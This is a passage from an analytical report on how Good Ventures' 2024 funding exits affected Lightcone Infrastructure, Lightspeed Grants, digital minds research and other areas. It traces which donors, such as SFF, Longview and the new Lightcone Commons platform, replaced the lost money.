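The policy may also have discouraged groups that still had funding. Habryka had heard of organisations getting strong hints that they might lose all their funding if they started work in one of the unwelcome areas. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions were having a chilling effect, said he hadn't intended it, and promised to try to reduce it. Because nobody had published the boundaries, a cautious grantee would probably have stayed further from them than necessary. Moskovitz had kept the details private because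 he expected people in effective altruism to fight over every one.

Habryka thought that the field would lose other donors as well. In his view, Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin had become interested partly because of unusual research into the far future and decision theory. Moskovitz found this counterintuitive and thought that effective altruism had been growing less attractive to other funders as it took on more of these areas. Neither offered much evidence about what donors wanted.

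### The risk of relying on one donor

Berger called the field's dependence on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes. With more donors, grantees would be less vulnerable if one donor left. Good Ventures would also be under less pressure and might find it easier to keep funding controversial work. Moskovitz wanted more donors too. FTX had made him feel that more large funders were on the way, but after its collapse that no longer seemed true.

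Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for much of the problem. He said its staff had discouraged him from working on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, which he built partly to help donors other than Tallinn give money away. A commenter asked why Open Philanthropy should have paid for a system that distributed Tallinn's money. Habryka replied that he had wanted help with software and running costs, not money for grants. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear about the discouragement and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time the field had lost.

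Open Philanthropy then put more effort into finding other donors. Berger reported that they supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. The dollar amount from other donors more than doubled in 2025, but their share rose to at most a fifth (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Habryka doubted that a large new donor should go through Open Philanthropy, because its staff would still worry about Moskovitz's preferences. Moskovitz thought his influence came from the lack of other donors and would fade as they arrived, and he offered to leave the board.

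Another suggestion was for Good Ventures to make a single large donation to an independent fund, which would then choose its own grants, including ones Moskovitz disliked. He had proposed this himself, but his team convinced him that critics would still hold him responsible. In San Francisco, many people associated him with Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for, because he had funded a group that later backed Boudin.

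Habryka agreed that an endowment wouldn't protect Moskovitz's reputation. He favoured it because it would create a funder that Moskovitz couldn't overrule, though by 2024 he thought it was probably too late. An endowment that paid out $17 million a year indefinitely, at 5% of its value, would need about $340 million, twice what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024. A ten-year fund would need half that, even without investment returns. Moskovitz said he might come back to the idea in a few years if other large donors never appeared.

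## Who took up the work that Good Ventures dropped?

No single funder took over the dropped work. SFF and many individual donors kept Lightcone Infrastructure going, though it had very little cash in reserve. After 16 months, Good Ventures became willing to fund research on digital minds, and to consider more right-of-centre AI policy and macrostrategy case by case. It is unclear whether anyone replaced the money for the summer programmes or the Czech community groups. In July 2026, Habryka launched a new funding platform, and Moskovitz tentatively offered it about $5 million.

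Another funder replaces Good Ventures' money only if it gives more than it was already giving. If SFF gave a group $400,000 before Good Ventures left and $500,000 afterwards, it replaced at most $100,000, and it might have increased the grant anyway. The FTX Future Fund couldn't replace any of the money because it had closed in 2022.

### Lightcone Infrastructure

Besides LessWrong, Lightcone runs Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Good Ventures had been giving it about $1.3 million a year.

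The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2023) recommended $410,000 for Lightcone in the second half of 2023, before the exit. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $513,500 for 2024, so at first SFF covered very little of the loss. In 2025 it recommended $1.311 million, though $500,000 of that was a matching pledge. The 2025 total was $901,000 more than in late 2023, an increase equal to about 70% of what Good Ventures had been paying each year. SFF also ran a $21 million round in the first half of 2023, and any grant to Lightcone in that round would make the true increase smaller.

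Lightcone also appealed to the public in late 2024, asking for $3 million and raising just over $2 million. The target was so high because Lightcone owed two years of interest on Lighthaven's mortgage, at $1 million a year. Habryka blamed the delayed payment on the disruption after FTX collapsed, so Good Ventures wasn't the only cause of the shortage.

Lightcone Infrastructure described its 2025 finances in a second appeal that December. Lighthaven cost $3.6 million, including that year's interest, and earned $3.2 million from clients. LessWrong and the other projects cost another $1.7 million, and the overdue interest added $1 million. Donations almost exactly covered the remaining $3.1 million. Even if all the money SFF recommended in 2025 had already arrived, more than half of the donations came from elsewhere.

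This was enough to carry on, but Lightcone had less than a month's costs in the bank. Habryka wanted $2 million to continue as before in 2026, and expected to close the organisation and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026 the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) showed $1.46 million, just above the minimum, though it may leave out gifts made elsewhere. SFF had promised to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million raised, or about $180,000 on $1.46 million. Lightcone's separate appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, raised only $82,005 towards a $1 million goal.

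Few institutions have taken up the work. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects connected to effective altruism, made a grant to Lightcone, but Habryka didn't expect another because he thought the fund's new leaders would worry more about being associated with Lightcone. He said most large funders couldn't support Lightcone for political or institutional reasons, even when their staff thought well of it. Eli Rose, a Coefficient grantmaker who had worked on several earlier grants to Lightcone, considered LessWrong's influence strongly positive.

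Some of Good Ventures' money probably still reached Lightcone as rent, since groups that Coefficient supports hold events at Lighthaven. The venue's largest client was MATS, which paid about $1.2 million in 2025, over a third of Lighthaven's income. MATS has since decided to move its programme elsewhere. Habryka thought other clients would eventually pay more per day, but not soon enough to replace the lost income in 2026.

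Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, gave Lightcone $3,000 in the first appeal. But he thought that once Lightcone had the roughly $3 million it needed to avoid serious cuts, further money would probably do more good elsewhere.

### Lightspeed Grants

Lightspeed Grants, which mostly supported individuals and small projects, did not continue after 2023. It had distributed Tallinn's $9.62 million in grants of $1,000 to nearly $500,000. Habryka said he stopped working on the program largely because Open Philanthropy had cut off support for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong. He thought discouragement from Open Philanthropy's staff had an even bigger effect.

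Open Philanthropy made the cut that hurt Lightspeed in 2023, so it was not part of the exits that Good Ventures announced in June 2024. Lightcone lost support for staff and software, not money for grants.

Tallinn could have given the same amount through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) instead, but he apparently didn't do so straight away, since SFF's rounds fell from $42 million in 2023, including Lightspeed's grants, to $24 million in 2024. The 2025 round was $35 million, still less than the 2023 total, and included only a few grants for individual researchers' work. People who wanted a few thousand dollars for a small project had one fewer option, though the Long-Term Future Fund still made grants like these.

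### Summer programmes and Czech groups

SFF recommended $85,000 in 2025 for FABRIC, which runs the ESPR summer programme. $75,000 of this was a matching pledge, so FABRIC could count on only $10,000. FABRIC doesn't appear in SFF's results for late 2023 or 2024, which suggests that the money was new. It is unknown how much of ESPR's loss the money covered. SPARC, the other summer programme, doesn't appear in any of the three sets of results. It may have found private donors or raised its fees.

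The Czech groups are harder to trace because Habryka didn't name them. One may be Epistea, a Prague nonprofit that supports several projects. It received $229,000 for its own work through Lightspeed in 2023. SFF's next two rounds list no general grant to Epistea, but they do list money for projects it hosts. The largest is a research group, Alignment of Complex Systems, whose recommended funding rose from $64,000 in 2024 to $706,000 in 2025. That money is for research and wouldn't replace a budget for community building.

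### Digital minds

Moskovitz said in 2024 that research on digital minds didn't yet need much money. He hoped another funder would pay for it and explain it to the public.

The Rethink Priorities respondent, who suspected a significant loss, also said the organisation had raised some replacement money but had no long-term commitments. Insect welfare, which Good Ventures dropped at the same time, was in a better position because another foundation, the Navigation Fund, had promised to sustain Rethink's work on it through 2026.

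In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $166,000 for Rethink's Worldview Investigation Team, which studies AI consciousness among other subjects. The grant was for general support, so it is unclear how much went to work on digital minds. Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and the Navigation Fund also invited applications that year for fellowships and projects on digital sentience. This is the clearest case of large funders moving into an area that Good Ventures had declined to fund, but the total they awarded is unclear.

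Good Ventures changed its position in October 2025 and said it was open to Open Philanthropy's recommendations on digital minds. Open Philanthropy's staff hadn't yet decided which team would handle the grants or whether to invite applications. They said the change wasn't very large in practice, because they could already take promising proposals to other donors.

The amount Good Ventures has since given to the area is unknown. Its return makes the field's future more secure but doesn't help anyone who gave up on a project in the 16 months before it.

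### Right-of-centre AI policy and macrostrategy

The October 2025 change was more limited for these two areas. Good Ventures agreed to consider a wider range of proposals, but only case by case. It didn't announce any change for the rationality community, and two months later Habryka wrote that Coefficient's staff still couldn't recommend grants to Lightcone.

SFF recommended $189,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank that works on technology policy, in the second half of 2023, $518,000 in 2024 and $777,000 in 2025. These grants grew mainly because SFF's rounds did, as the think tank received between 2% and 3% of the money that SFF's evaluators recommended in each round. There is also no clear evidence that the think tank had lost money from Good Ventures, leaving a gap for Tallinn to fill.

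The same check weakens the case that SFF rescued Lightcone. Lightcone's share was 4.5% in late 2023, 2.7% in 2024 and 3.8% in 2025. After the exit, SFF gave Lightcone much more money, which Lightcone badly needed, but didn't give it higher priority over other applicants.

If Muehlhauser was right that good proposals from right-of-centre policy groups were scarcer than funding, Good Ventures' exit did these groups little harm. But organisations that expected a refusal may never have sent a proposal.

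SFF's macrostrategy grants are too small to have replaced a major funder. The Macrostrategy Research Initiative, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, received a speculation grant of $170,000 in the 2024 round and one of $80,000 in the 2025 round. Both times, the evaluators later recommended less than the speculation grant.

Forethought, which studies how society could handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, was in a stronger position. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reported enough money to maintain existing work until mid-December 2026 and asked for another $3.9 million to expand. SFF's $103,000 that year was less than 3% of that request. Forethought evidently had other donors, but it isn't clear whether they were funding anything that Good Ventures had dropped.

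### Did Longview and Schmidt Sciences fill the gaps?

Except in digital minds, there is little sign that Longview's growth replaced work that Good Ventures dropped. Most of the increase in Longview's AI giving seems to have come in 2026, about two years after the exits. Longview could easily have covered the losses from the AI exits, which were at most $17 million a year, or about 5% of the $350 million it might direct in 2026. But its clients had no obligation to look for work that Good Ventures had left.

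Tallinn also helped Longview grow. SFF recommended $522,000 for Longview's own costs in 2024, slightly more than it recommended for Lightcone. That may have been a good way to bring in other donors, but any benefit to the dropped areas would have been indirect.

Schmidt Sciences' safety grants are mostly for technical research, which Good Ventures never stopped supporting. Other new money has also gone to technical research. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners, for example, assembled £27 million for the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. It received more than 800 applications and chose 60 in its first round. These funds make the field less dependent on Good Ventures, but rationality summer camps and conservative think tanks would rarely qualify for them.

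### What more money would have paid for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes some evidence about which projects remained short of money. After its 2025 round, it reran its algorithm with larger budgets to show other donors where another $5 million or $15 million would go. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the results.

With $15 million more, the largest increases would have gone to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities ($1.21 million), the biosecurity group SecureBio ($950,000) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on policy ($840,000). The Foundation for American Innovation would have received $230,000 more, Forethought $170,000 more, and Lightcone at most $220,000 more, some or all of it probably for independent researchers whose grants Lightcone administers. These last three increases total at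 most $620,000, or about 4% of the extra money.

By this measure, most of the unmet need was in work that Good Ventures still supported. But the list covers only groups that applied to SFF, and it leaves out most increases below $100,000, so a summer programme that needed $50,000 might not appear. Lightcone's small share is surprising for an organisation that was close to running out of cash. The evaluators may have thought that the $1.3 million they had already recommended was enough, or that Lightcone's many supporters would provide the rest.

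### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, lets donors share applications and evaluators as well as costs. The tentative list of funders for the first round in *Lightcone Commons* included:

- $10 million from Tallinn, if other funders gave at least $10 million
- about $5 million from Moskovitz, and $10 million over the first year if the first round went well
- more than $5 million from two anonymous donors
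- about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, which makes similar grants
- about $300,000 from two smaller donors

The donors other than Moskovitz and Tallinn had offered about $9.3 million, so without Moskovitz the round might have narrowly missed Tallinn's condition. But the anonymous donors had promised only minimum amounts and could have made up the difference.

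Moskovitz is using a platform run by Habryka, whose organisation he had stopped funding, but the arrangement gives both men something they wanted in 2024. Moskovitz keeps full control of his $5 million. He can choose projects himself or follow evaluators he trusts, and none of the money has to go to the areas he dropped. Habryka gets a group of funders whose grants Moskovitz can't block.

The other funders are more likely to support the areas that Good Ventures dropped. The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund are open to paying for rationality groups, and several of the evaluators, including Habryka, come from the rationality community. Individuals and companies can apply as well as charities. Funders can also give people they choose a budget for immediate grants, which would restore some of what applicants lost when Lightspeed ended.

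The platform could help Lightcone's finances too. It charges funders a 3% fee on top of their grants, with discounts for the largest, and evaluators receive another 2%. A $20 million round would earn the platform up to $600,000. Habryka hoped to hold one every three months, which would bring in as much as $2.4 million a year, more than the $2 million in donations that Lightcone wanted for 2026. Some of the fee has to cover the platform's running costs, and funders may not keep giving at this rate.

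Not all of the first round can be counted as replacement funding. Tallinn's $10 million adds to the total only if he doesn't give less through SFF, and the two funds were already making grants. The most plausible new money is the roughly $10 million from Moskovitz and the anonymous donors, though they might otherwise have given some of it elsewhere.

Habryka planned to announce the recommendations by about 23 October 2026. No results were easy to find in early December. Funders have two months to pay after they approve the final list, so some grants might still have been unpaid by then even if the round finished on time.

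Nobody has published the losses for most of the dropped areas, so the table can give only a partial account.

| Area | Money lost | Replacement found | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $1.3M a year | Up to $0.9M more from SFF in 2025 than in late 2023, part of it conditional; individual donations | Operating, but dependent on yearly fundraising |
| Lightspeed Grants | Support for staff and software, amount unknown | None before Lightcone Commons | Ended after 2023; similar platform launched in July 2026 |
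| ESPR | Unknown | $85,000 from SFF in 2025, of which $75,000 was conditional | Unknown |
| SPARC | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Czech community groups | Unknown | No clear replacement | Unknown |
| Digital minds | Unknown; mostly work that Good Ventures declined to start | Some from Longview, Macroscopic, the Navigation Fund and possibly SFF; total unknown | Good Ventures open to grants since October 2025 |
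| Right-of-centre AI policy | Unknown | SFF gave one think tank $0.6M more in 2025 than in late 2023, probably not as a replacement | Good Ventures considers a wider range case by case |
| Macrostrategy | Unknown | Small SFF grants; other donors' share unknown | Good Ventures considers proposals case by case |
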